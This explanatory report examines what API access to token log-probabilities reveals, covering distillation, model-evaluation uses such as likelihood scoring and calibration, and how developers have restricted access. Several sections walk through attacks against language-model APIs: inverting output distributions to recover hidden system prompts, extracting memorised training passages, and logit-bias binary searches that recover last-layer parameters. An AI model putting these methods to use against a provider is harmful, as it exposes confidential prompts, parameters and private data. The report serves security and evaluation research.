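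OpenAI also tested how much a teacher model's hidden reasoning helps to train a student model. It trained one student on the teacher's exact reasoning and another on what users normally see: answers, reasoning summaries and records of tool use. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the first student usually did better after initial training. After further training, the second student did better unless both could use the most computing power tested. The output users normally see was therefore already good training material.

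None of these accounts mentions log-probabilities. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude API among those that return no probabilities, yet companies allegedly copied Claude on a very large scale. Withholding log-probabilities therefore does not prevent copying. It may well make copying slower or more expensive, but the campaigns can't show whether it does, because people who couldn't get log-probabilities had to use text.

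Log-probabilities for the hidden reasoning would be much more sensitive than those for the final answer. The token the model wrote is usually near the top of a top-k list, so anyone with such a list for every step could work out most of the reasoning.

### Recovering a hidden prompt

Companies that build products on someone else's model often put secret instructions before the user's message. Morris, Zhao and colleagues showed in *Language Model Inversion* (2023) that the next-token distribution can reveal these instructions. They first replaced one word near the start of each of 100 Wikipedia passages with a synonym and compared the distributions much later in the text. The probabilities of likely tokens hardly changed, but those of unlikely tokens still differed slightly.

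They then trained a small language model to recover the original prompt from those differences, using 2.33 million prompts and the distributions that Llama 2 7B produced after them. They split each distribution's 32,000 log-probabilities into 42 blocks and fed these to the small model as if they were 42 words. The table compares this method with guessing the prompt from the text of a reply and with asking the target model to reveal it. F1 measures how much the tokens of the guess and the original prompt overlap, on a scale of 0 to 100.

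| Method | Base model, exact | Base model, F1 | Chat model, exact | Chat model, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 26.6% | 77.8 | 23.4% | 75.8 |
| Text of a reply | not given | not given | 0% | 65.1 |
| Best of 20 requests to reveal it | 36.5% | 68.4 | 0% | 32.9 |

An outsider could guess much of a prompt's wording from the output text alone, but could recover exact prompts from the chat model only by using the probability distribution. Even then, the guesses often had the right form but the wrong names. For example, a question about Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* was reconstructed as one about *The Catcher in the Rye*.

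The results apply to prompts of at most 64 tokens, and many real system prompts are far longer. On two sets of human-written prompts from narrower sources, exact recovery from the chat model fell to 8.2% and 6.6%. F1 also fell, from 75.8 on the 7B chat model to 43.6 on the 13B version, which wasn't used in training.

Recovery was poor until the inverter had almost the whole distribution, so an API that returns a top-20 list reveals little unless the user can rebuild the rest with logit bias. Morris and colleagues concluded that the only foolproof protection was to return text alone, at a temperature of zero. But their logit-bias search works at a temperature of zero, so a provider would have to remove logit bias too. They also suggested that a better attack could use the distributions at several positions instead of one. None of this matters much if the evaluator already has the hidden instructions.

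### Drawing out training data

Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, including private emails and copyrighted books. Liu and colleagues measure this risk by the number of queries an attacker would need, on average, to make the model emit a protected passage. If that number is at least $2^b$ for every passage of l tokens, they call the API (l, b)-inextractable.

Their estimate uses the rank of each correct token. If the next token of the passage ranks third, a user who can limit sampling to the three most likely tokens, and raise the temperature until all three are about equally likely, will get the right one about a third of the time. Under these settings, a token of rank r has at most a 1/r chance of being sampled. The estimate uses 1/r when the token is among the m tokens whose probabilities the API returns, and the model's ordinary probability when it isn't. Multiplying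 these values gives the estimated chance of generating the whole passage.

Take a three-token passage, A then C then B, with the toy distribution from before at each position:

| Probabilities returned (m) | Chance of the passage | Expected queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.644 × 0.087 × 0.237 | 75 |
| 1 | 1 × 0.087 × 0.237 | 48 |
| 2 | 1 × 0.087 × 1/2 | 23 |
| 3 or more | 1 × 1/3 × 1/2 | 6 |

The estimate describes a worst case. It assumes an attacker who picks the best settings for every token, which requires knowing the correct token's rank in advance. Liu and colleagues accept that no real attacker could do this. The link to m is also partly an assumption, because the 1/r limit comes from control over sampling, which an API can offer without returning any probabilities. Their survey lists Claude's API as one that does this.

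Liu and colleagues tested GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B on their own machines, where they could set m freely. With a limit of $2^{32}$ expected queries, about 4.3 billion, an attacker could extract 20% of the tested book passages from the original Llama model. Instruction tuning and further training against verbatim copying cut this to 0.4%, and adding API limits cut it to 0.03%. Training achieved most of the reduction. They recommend lowering m as a defence but don't give a figure for its effect alone.

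Restricting log-probabilities does not protect the passages a model has memorised best. If the model ranks every correct token first, a user can supply the opening words, set the temperature to zero and get the rest in a single query, even from an API that returns only text.

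## What developers have restricted and what the restrictions stop

In 2023 and 2024, OpenAI and Google reduced what their APIs revealed about token probabilities, partly to stop users from extracting model parameters. OpenAI's reasoning models later began to reject requests for log-probabilities, and the documentation lists this limit without explaining it. When an evaluator asks for an exception, safeguards against extraction may satisfy a developer that fears extraction, but they won't remove an obstacle that exists for another reason.

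### The changes of 2023 and 2024

Until 2023, users of OpenAI's API could get log-probabilities for a passage they supplied by combining the "echo" and "logprobs" settings. Carlini and colleagues report that OpenAI then stopped accepting the two together but kept each one available alone. They compare the change to a security defence but don't give OpenAI's motive.

Attackers could partly make up for the loss by making the model repeat a token, as in the last-layer attack. Testers could work around it on an endpoint that continues raw text by using logit bias to force each token of a passage in turn, then calculating that token's original log-probability from the reply. A 100-token passage would take up to 200 requests instead of one.

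After Carlini and colleagues disclosed their attack, OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. OpenAI reportedly did this in March 2024 by stopping logit bias from altering the log-probabilities in the top-k list. Carlini and colleagues don't specify what either company changed, so the account of OpenAI's change and the details of Google's are unconfirmed.

If OpenAI's change worked as reported, it would have defeated the top-five method, because a user could no longer push hidden tokens into the list. The top-one method would fail too, since it measures how a bias on one token shifts the log-probability of another. But if the server returned the unadjusted log-probability of the selected token, a user could force any token with a large bias and read its value directly. Blocking this would also end the testers' workaround for scoring a passage.

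Carlini and colleagues had similarly suggested refusing any request that uses both logit bias and log-probabilities. They estimated that their attack would cost ten times as much with logit bias alone as with both.

### Refusals by reasoning models

OpenAI's reasoning models have a setting called reasoning effort, which lets users choose how much the model reasons before it answers. A user's table in the forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* lists six o-series models, from o1 to o4-mini, none of which has an effort level of "none". The user also notes that reasoning models generally don't accept sampling settings.

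GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released on 13 November 2025, added a reasoning setting called "none" for faster replies, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. GPT-5.2, released on 11 December, accepts requests for log-probabilities only at that setting, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*. At any other setting, the API returns an error. The original GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano reject such requests at every setting. One error message that users have posted reads "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

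Even permitted requests sometimes failed. In the undated forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user tested four models released between November 2025 and March 2026. All four returned a log-probability for the sampled token. GPT-5.1 also returned a top-five list, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned an internal server error when the user requested two or more alternatives. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 with reasoning effort set to "none", while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. Because these were errors rather than refusals, they look more like a fault than a policy. An evaluator working at the time would still have been unable to get the alternatives from the affected models.

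GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, removed the option. OpenAI says the model doesn't support log-probabilities, a reasoning effort of "none", or custom values for temperature or top_p (a setting that limits sampling to the likeliest tokens). GPT-6.1 Sol, released on 29 September, reportedly lacks "none" as well. That report is unconfirmed because the model's release note mentions neither "none" nor log-probabilities and refers users to a separate guide for reasoning settings.

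Concern about extraction may have played some part in these refusals, because OpenAI could have kept the chain of thought hidden by withholding log-probabilities only for the reasoning, not for the final answer. OpenAI also withdrew temperature and top_p. Carlini and colleagues had warned that sampling controls could leak logits too, even though they return no numbers, so the withdrawal may not have been just a general simplification of the settings.

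### What current models return

The table gives the latest evidence for each provider, with some older models for comparison.

| Provider and model | Date of evidence | Log-probabilities | Largest k | Logit bias | Scoring of supplied text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
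| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | No | None | Unconfirmed | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 | User reports, March 2026 or later | Yes, at effort "none" | 20 in one report | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.2 | Undated guide; model released 11 December 2025 | Only at effort "none" | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Anthropic, Claude API | 2026, Liu and colleagues | No | None | Unconfirmed | No |
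| Google, current Gemini models | November 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2026, Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Any open-weight model on the user's own vLLM server | Undated manual | Yes | Full vocabulary | Unconfirmed | Yes |

The summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2* page mentions conversation settings, speed options and availability but not log-probabilities. OpenAI's general API reference still describes top-20 log-probability lists and logit bias, but support differs between models, so the reference can't fill the gaps in the table. The vLLM row shows how much an evaluator can get from an open-weight model, but closed models are usually the ones that need outside testing.

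### Recovering logits from text alone

An API that returns only text but accepts logit bias still reveals the logits. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the token with the highest logit. *Language Model Inversion* uses a search to find the smallest bias that makes the model pick a different token, and that bias equals the gap between the two tokens' logits.

Take the earlier example, in which tokens A to D have logits 3, 2, 1 and 0. To find D's gap from A, a user who knows that it lies between 0 and 10 starts in the middle:

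| Bias added to D | Token returned | Range left for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | D | 0 to 5 |
| 2.5 | A | 2.5 to 5 |
| 3.75 | D | 2.5 to 3.75 |
| 3.125 | D | 2.5 to 3.125 |
| 2.8125 | A | 2.8125 to 3.125 |

The true gap is 3, and each further query halves the remaining range. Recovering a whole distribution takes one query per token in the vocabulary for each bit of precision, or 320,000 queries for Llama 2's 32,000 tokens at 10 bits. The searches are independent, so a user can run them all at once.

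Carlini and colleagues made the search faster by biasing many tokens in each query. Biasing one token reveals only whether the model outputs that token, which is at most one bit of information. OpenAI's API then allowed users to bias up to 300 tokens, so a reply could show which of 301 candidates the model chose and give about eight bits. Their best text-only method needed at most twice the theoretical minimum number of queries.

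The next table compares their methods. The last two columns apply the measured rates to a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden dimension of 4,096.

| Method | Log-probabilities returned | Bits of precision | Queries per logit | Queries for one distribution | Queries to find the hidden dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-five with a reference token | 5 | 23.0 | 0.25 | 25,000 | 4.2 million |
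| Top-one | 1 | 6.1 | 1.0 | 100,000 | 17 million |
| Simple binary search | None | 7.2 | 10.0 | 1 million | 168 million |
| Hyperrectangle search | None | 15.7 | 5.4 | 540,000 | 91 million |
| One-of-n search | None | 18.0 | 3.7 | 370,000 | 62 million |

Without log-probabilities, the best method takes about 15 times as many queries as the top-five method and is 5 bits less precise. The top-one method needs fewer queries than any text-only search but is the least accurate method. A provider that cut its list of log-probabilities to one entry would therefore achieve little, because an attacker who needed more precision could ignore that entry and use a text-only search.

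The extra expense would deter a hobbyist more than a company. If Carlini and colleagues' factor of ten holds for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a text-only attack would cost about $2,000 to recover the hidden dimension and $20,000 to recover the full last layer. Time could be a bigger obstacle, since recovering the full last layer of the model in the table would take about 1.5 billion text-only queries, or about 105 days at 10,000 requests a minute.

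Carlini and colleagues used only the top-five method on OpenAI's models, because the others would have cost much more, so these tests don't show whether the text-only searches would succeed against a production model's last layer. Eighteen bits of precision would probably be enough, since the attack worked on open models that use a 16-bit number format. Six bits might be too few to separate the real dimensions from rounding error.

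### What removing both features stops

If an API offers neither log-probabilities nor logit bias, a reply at a temperature of zero shows only which token has the highest logit. This blocks every method in the table above. Removing logit bias also takes away a feature that customers use to constrain a model's output or to imitate the effect of fine-tuning.

Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing logit bias with a block-list, which lets a user ban tokens but not promote them. They expect this to stop the attack. But the block-list would need a length limit if the API also returned log-probabilities calculated after the ban, because a user could keep the top token as a reference, ban the next four, read the four behind them, and continue down the vocabulary. With at most 300 bans, the user would see only about the 300 most likely tokens, far fewer than the attack requires.

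Sampling settings can still reveal probabilities. With top_p, for example, the model samples only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value. In the toy example, A has a probability of 0.644. At a top_p of 0.64, the model can return only A, while at 0.65 it returns B about a quarter of the time. A user who finds the value at which B first appears learns A's probability from text alone. This method doesn't work on GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't accept custom temperature or top_p values.

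The only remaining way to estimate token probabilities is to count tokens across many replies, which takes too many samples for rare tokens. The last-layer attack requires accurate values for thousands of tokens after thousands of prompts, so counting is impractical.

Counting answers is even less useful to an attacker when the model reasons before answering, because the answers then come from many different internal vectors. Their frequencies give an average over those vectors, which is often what an evaluator wants, but an attacker using the rank argument needs the logits from one vector at a time.

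A developer could also hide a model's true width without changing the API. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, which has a hidden dimension of 768, appear to have one of 1,024 by adding columns to the output projection matrix and feeding them random numbers too small to change the predictions much. A rival with access to log-probabilities could still use them for distillation.

None of these measures stops distillation from text or the extraction of well-memorised passages.

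### Probabilities for answers the customer defines

GPT-6 Astra returns no log-probabilities, but OpenAI offers another kind of probability through its paid Decisions API. A customer submits text or images with a list of questions and permitted answers, and the API returns numbers or choices instead of prose. OpenAI announced it as a limited preview on 29 September 2026, opened a public beta on 6 October and made it generally available on 22 October. It runs on GPT-6 Luna, a cheap reasoning model, and accepts up to 400 questions per request.

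Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026) describes the three types of question with the example of a damaged product:

- A "predicate" returns the probability that a statement is true, such as 0.9 that the product has visible damage.
- A "choice" picks one of the customer's options, such as return, exchange or repair.
- A "score" places the input on a scale that the customer defines, such as how severe the damage is.

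The score is an average of the levels weighted by their probabilities, as TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI Decisions API* explains. If levels 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the score is 2.1. Probabilities of 0, 0.9 and 0.1 give the same score, so a customer who receives only the average can't tell whether the model put most of the probability on level 2 or spread it across all three.

The service charges $0.10 per million input tokens, which is GPT-6 Luna's ordinary input price, and nothing for output. OpenAI claims the service is up to ten times as fast as the same model on the standard API. TypeSafe, Perplexity and Cloudflare sell similar decision models, so there is evidently a market for probabilities without a list of tokens.

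The design could protect the last layer even if the numbers came straight from the logits. A question with ten options gives at most nine gaps between logits, far fewer than the last-layer attack needs from each internal vector. The model presumably reads the options as part of its input, so an attacker who changes the options also changes the internal vector and can't combine the answers to two questions into one longer list. A limit on the number of options would then be enough to block the attack, though a rival could still train a classifier on the answers.

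Evaluators can't assume these numbers are GPT-6 Luna's own token probabilities, because neither OpenAI's changelog nor the press accounts explain how the server calculates them. The server may rescale the probabilities of the permitted answers so that they add up to one. In the toy example, if B and C were the only options, B's probability would rise from 0.237 to 0.731. It would also be 0.731 if the model almost never wrote either token, as long as the ratio of their probabilities stayed the same. OpenAI advises customers to include a fallback option such as "other", which is consistent with rescaling but doesn't prove it.

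OpenAI may also adjust the numbers so that they match how often the answers are correct. If a model is asked whether a product is damaged, a token probability of 0.9 for "yes" describes how likely the model is to write "yes", not how likely the product is to be damaged. In an example from *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026), a customer complains of a double charge, and the API gives the billing department a probability of 0.95 and a confidence of 0.93. The confidence might be the lead over the next option, if that option had a probability of 0.02, or it might be calculated separately.

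An outsider could ask GPT-6 Luna the same question many times through the ordinary API and compare how often it gives each answer with the probability the Decisions API reports. A large difference would show that the reported probabilities and the measured frequencies aren't interchangeable, though the server may word the question differently and allow less reasoning. Even a close match would apply only to GPT-6 Luna. The Decisions API doesn't offer GPT-6 Astra, so evaluators can't use it to measure how likely OpenAI's stronger models are to do something dangerous.

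## Measuring ability and confidence from probabilities

Evaluators routinely use token probabilities to measure how often a model answers correctly and whether its confidence matches its accuracy. If the API returns only text, they have to ask each question many times or ask the model how sure it is. Repeated questions cost more, and stated confidence is often wrong. Lacking probabilities matters more for some kinds of test than others, and it matters less than one might expect for models that reason before answering.

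### Scoring candidate answers

In a likelihood-based test, the model doesn't write anything. The evaluator supplies a question x and several candidate answers, and the server returns the log-probability of every token in each answer. For an answer y with m tokens, the evaluator adds them up:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The evaluator takes the candidate answer with the highest total log-probability as the model's choice. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains that the model can score all of a candidate's tokens in one pass. If every candidate is a single letter, one pass scores all the candidates.

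Raw totals favour short answers, because every extra token lowers the sum. Suppose the question is "What makes bread dough rise?" and the model gives these (invented) log-probabilities to two answers:

| | "Heat" | "Gas released by the yeast" |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 1 | 5 |
| Total log-probability | -2.0 | -4.5 |
| Per token | -2.0 | -0.9 |
| Per character | -0.50 | -0.18 |
| Total without the question | -7.0 | -19.0 |
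| Gain from seeing the question | 5.0 | 14.5 |

"Heat" scores highest on the raw total, while the yeast answer scores highest on both length-adjusted measures. Two models may split the same answer into different numbers of tokens, so some evaluators divide by characters or bytes instead of tokens. The last row subtracts the answer's log-probability when the prompt is only a placeholder such as "Answer:". This corrects for phrases that have a high probability whatever the question.

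Evaluators haven't settled on one rule. According to *OLMES* (2024), lm-evaluation-harness generally reports both the raw and the per-character result, while the GPT-3 report and the HELM test suite use a rule chosen for each task. Two evaluators can therefore publish different scores for the same model from identical probabilities.

Perplexity is another form of the per-token average:

$$\mathrm{perplexity}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\right)$$

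The yeast answer has a perplexity of e^0.9, or about 2.5, which is the uncertainty of a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens. "Heat" has a perplexity of 7.4. Evaluators also compute perplexity over whole documents to measure how well a model predicts ordinary text. Biderman and colleagues note that the usual way of cutting long documents into separate windows favours models that can read longer windows.

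### Tests that a text-only API can't run

Biderman and colleagues develop lm-evaluation-harness, which sends a model three main kinds of request:

| Request | What the server must return | Examples | Possible with text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | Log-probability of a supplied answer | ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, PIQA, OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA | No |
| Rolling log-likelihood | Log-probability of a whole document | WikiText, C4 | No |
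| Generation | The model's reply | GSM8K (school mathematics) | Yes |

Most of the tests in the first row come from NVIDIA's list, which also includes Social IQA, MuSR and a version of BIG-Bench Hard.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has the same problem with Inspect, its own testing software. Inspect can compute perplexity for a whole text or just for a target answer, but UK AISI's manual page *Perplexity* lists only two supported providers, vLLM and Amazon's SageMaker, and SageMaker must itself be running vLLM. The institute could use these functions on an open-weight model it hosts, but not on a closed model through the developer's ordinary API.

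An evaluator can rewrite most of the question-and-answer tests by listing the options and asking the model to answer with the letter of its choice. Biderman and colleagues object that this adds variation from the wording of the prompt and from the program that reads the replies. They describe the alternative, trusting the developer's own figures, as letting developers grade their own homework.

### Whether written answers give the same score

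*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) argues for likelihood scoring. A program that searches a model's reply for an answer letter may miss a correct answer inside a sentence. Likelihood scoring avoids this problem because it doesn't require reading a reply. In principle, it also gives the same result on every run, though Finlayson and colleagues saw small variations in OpenAI's API.

The dataset's authors also claim that likelihood scoring reduces the influence of how the options are worded and ordered. But the prompt style can still change the results. Biderman and colleagues tested models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, using two common prompt styles. In one, the software scored the text of each answer. In the other, the prompt listed the options and the software scored their letters. Mixtral 8x7B got 56.7% with the first style and 81.3% with the second, while GPT-NeoX-20B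 fell from 38.0% to 26.6%, which is close to guessing.

In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) compared likelihoods with written answers on a much larger scale. They used a language model to turn every option in about 89,000 multiple-choice questions into a plain statement, then tested 95 open models with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters. For each question, they recorded which statement had the lowest perplexity and, separately, which option the model wrote when asked.

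Accuracy from the statements improved slowly with model size and hardly changed with instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Accuracy from written answers was often lower than this in small models, but it rose steeply and ended far higher. Choosing among options shown together is probably easier than giving the true statement the highest probability.

Bondielli and colleagues also ran a control that kept the question and the options in the prompt and scored the answers by likelihood, as most standard tests do. Accuracy followed the same pattern as it did for written answers. The control covered 51 models, none of them reasoning models. It still suggests that an evaluator who loses access to likelihoods can usually replace a standard multiple-choice test with a written one, but that a written test can't recover the ranking of statements.

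Multiple-choice tests may not be worth preserving. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models can often pick the right answer on popular tests without seeing the question, by exploiting patterns in the options. The paper proposes a method that needs only text, in which the model answers freely without seeing the options and a second model compares the reply with a reference answer. On questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, the second model's grades agreed with human graders about as closely as the graders agreed with each other, while multiple-choice scores aligned poorly with the human grades.

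### How much precision probabilities add

The best-defined benefit of log-probabilities is lower random error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a larger pool and splits the uncertainty in the average score into two parts. If p is the model's chance of answering a question correctly and n is the number of questions, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average score}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p) + \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{n}$$

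Var(p) comes from the choice of questions, some of which are harder than others. The term p(1 − p) comes from luck, because a model with a 70% chance of success on a question will sometimes fail it. The evaluator can remove this second term by reading p from the log-probabilities instead of marking one reply as 1 or 0.

Miller works through a test whose success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Var(p) is then 1/12. The average of p is 1/2 and the average of p² is 1/3, so the luck term is 1/2 − 1/3, or 1/6. One sample per question gives a total variance of 1/4, and reading the probabilities leaves 1/12. Asking each question K times and averaging the results divides only the luck term by K. With 300 questions, the standard errors are:

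| Method | Requests | Variance per question | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sample | 300 | 0.250 | 2.9 |
| 2 samples | 600 | 0.167 | 2.4 |
| 4 samples | 1,200 | 0.125 | 2.0 |
| 10 samples | 3,000 | 0.100 | 1.8 |
| 20 samples | 6,000 | 0.092 | 1.7 |
| Probabilities | 300 | 0.083 | 1.7 |

Ten samples per question bring the standard error to within 10% of the lowest possible value. For short answers, the 3,000 requests this takes cost little. An evaluator with 900 suitable questions could also ask each one once and get the same standard error of 1.7 points.

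Log-probabilities help much more in a comparison of two similar models. If both models take the same test, they tend to find the same questions hard, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. The luck doesn't cancel. Suppose two versions of a model have success probabilities that are each spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.9. On 300 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 3.4 points with one sample per question, 1.3 points with ten, and 0.75 points with probabilities. Coming within 10% of that last figure would take about 95 samples per question from each version, or 57,000 requests instead of 600. (Miller gives a similar example with a correlation of 0.5 and arrives at a variance of 1/9 per question, but his formula gives 1/12, so he understates the gain from pairing.)

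Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the randomness in a model's answers. The model then always gives its most likely answer, so on true-or-false questions, every probability of a correct answer above one half becomes 1 and every one below becomes 0. If those probabilities are evenly spread between 0 and 1, this puts the variance back at 1/4. It can also shift the average. If the probabilities are evenly spread between 1/3 and 1, the true average is 67%, but the measured average at temperature zero is 75%.

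Other errors can be larger than the error that log-probabilities remove. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, so the results aren't independent. When Miller accounted for this with Anthropic models, the standard error rose by a factor of three, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. In the 300-question example, replacing single samples with probabilities reduces the standard error by a factor of only 1.7.

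Miller limits the method to tests without chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model gives its answer immediately. For everything else he recommends repeated samples.

### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The confidence can be a token probability, a number the model states, or the share of repeated samples that agree. To check calibration, an evaluator groups the answers by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. Plotting the share correct against confidence gives a reliability diagram. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points fall below it.

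Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. With N answers in M groups,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \left| \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

where |B_m| is the number of answers in group m, acc is the share that are correct, and conf is their average confidence. Here is an invented test with 100 answers:

| Confidence range | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
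|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 20 | 0.30 | 7 (35%) | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 9 (45%) | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 20 | 0.70 | 11 (55%) | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 40 | 0.95 | 30 (75%) | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.13, or 13 percentage points. Most of it comes from the 40 answers to which the model assigned the highest probabilities, ten of which were wrong.

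A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. This model got 57 of 100 answers right, so its ECE would have been zero if it had reported 0.57 every time. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore also reports two other measures. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence carries no information about correctness and 1 if every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

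### From GPT-4 to reasoning models

The best-known result on calibration came from a developer. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) compared the model's probabilities with its accuracy on part of MMLU. The two matched closely before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, but much less well afterwards. An outsider who could see only the model's text couldn't have made the same measurement, and customers normally can't access the version from before post-training.

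Later research mostly asks models to state their confidence, which works on any API. In summarising this research, *Position* (2026) reports that current models are often overconfident and that reinforcement learning, which also produces reasoning models, can make this worse. Direct tests of reasoning models have given mixed results.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) compared six reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models on six sets of questions. The reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Their calibration improved as the reasoning went on, and removing the parts where a model backtracked or tried another approach made it worse.

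*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found the opposite effect in one subject area when models reasoned for longer. ECE rose by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 for a Claude model between the lowest and highest reasoning settings. Some of the paper's evidence comes from questions that the models got wrong at every setting. On those questions, ECE equals the average confidence, so any increase in confidence counts as worse calibration.

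Length alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) reports a modest rise in ECE for small models once their reasoning exceeded 10,000 tokens, but DeepSeek-R1 became less confident in its longer reasoning chains, and its ECE stayed lower. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) found that more reasoning could raise confidence without a matching rise in accuracy, but limits that claim to small models and puzzles designed to mislead.

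These results are consistent with each other if reasoning usually improves stated confidence but can make it worse when a model spends longer on a mistaken idea. They all predate GPT-6 Astra, so they show what to test in current models but don't establish how those models behave.

Reasoning may worsen the calibration of token probabilities more than that of stated confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* compared several confidence measures in models that handle images and text, including MSP (a score based on the model's output probabilities) and agreement among repeated samples. MSP had the lowest ECE in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test without reasoning, but agreement had the lowest in 13 of 16 with reasoning. For one model on MathVista, reasoning raised the ECE of MSP from 0.047 to 0.200. Evaluators of a reasoning model might therefore do better to sample repeatedly, even if they have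 log-probabilities.

### Stated confidence and repeated samples

Asking a model for its confidence takes one request. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this method to 11 models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asks for the likelihood of every option on multiple-choice questions. This gives a kind of distribution from text alone, but the stated likelihoods may not match the model's token probabilities.

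Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared stated and token confidence on exactly the same answers. They asked five open models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters, for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. They then calculated the average probability per token of each guess, using a geometric mean, after different introductory text. These are averages over four sets of questions:

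| Confidence measure | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability, after the question alone | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability, in the reply where the model wrote the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Token confidence had a lower ECE than stated confidence whether Kim and Kang read it after the question alone or in the original reply, but it ranked answers better only in the original reply. The two token measures had similar ECEs but erred in opposite directions. After the question alone, token confidence averaged 0.149, probably because a chat model would rarely answer a plain question with a bare name or number. This average was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. In the original reply, the average was 0.732, above the accuracy in all 20. Changing the context reversed whether token or stated confidence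 had the lower ECE in 8 of the 20 combinations.

An evaluator with log-probabilities can still get a misleading answer by reading them in the wrong place. The result also suggests that limited access would be enough for this purpose, because the token measure with the best AUROC needs only the log-probabilities of the tokens the model generated, not a top-k list or the ability to score supplied text.

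Stated confidence also barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones when Kim and Kang put an answer into the model's reply and asked only for the probability that it was correct. In this test, the models tended to favour their own mistakes.

Log-probabilities can also make a model's stated confidence more precise. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model begin its confidence with "0." and reads the probabilities of the ten possible next digits. Each digit stands for the middle of its range, so 8 counts as 0.85. If the probabilities of 7, 8 and 9 are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the model's average confidence is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.95, or 0.86. An evaluator with access only to text would see one of the three digits and have to repeat the request to estimate the average.

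The other substitute is to ask the question several times and count how often the answers agree. This accounts for variation between chains of thought, but using few samples adds calibration error. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on yes-or-no questions, so that when it has a 70% chance of saying "yes", "yes" is right 70% of the time, and suppose these chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1. An evaluator who estimated each chance from repeated samples would find an ECE of 0.10 with four samples per question, about 0.045 with ten, and 0.005 with 100. A few samples can therefore reveal severe overconfidence, but not small calibration errors.

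*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* combined the two substitutes. It sampled most questions four times, took the most common answer, and averaged the confidence stated in the samples that gave it. The ECE was 17.6 percentage points on questions like those used in the paper's training and 30.5 on others. Further training reduced these figures to 9.7 and 18.2, but an external evaluator usually can't retrain the model. Some of the error may also come from the method rather than from the model's real overconfidence, and a perfect measurement would remove only that part.

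### Where log-probabilities stop helping

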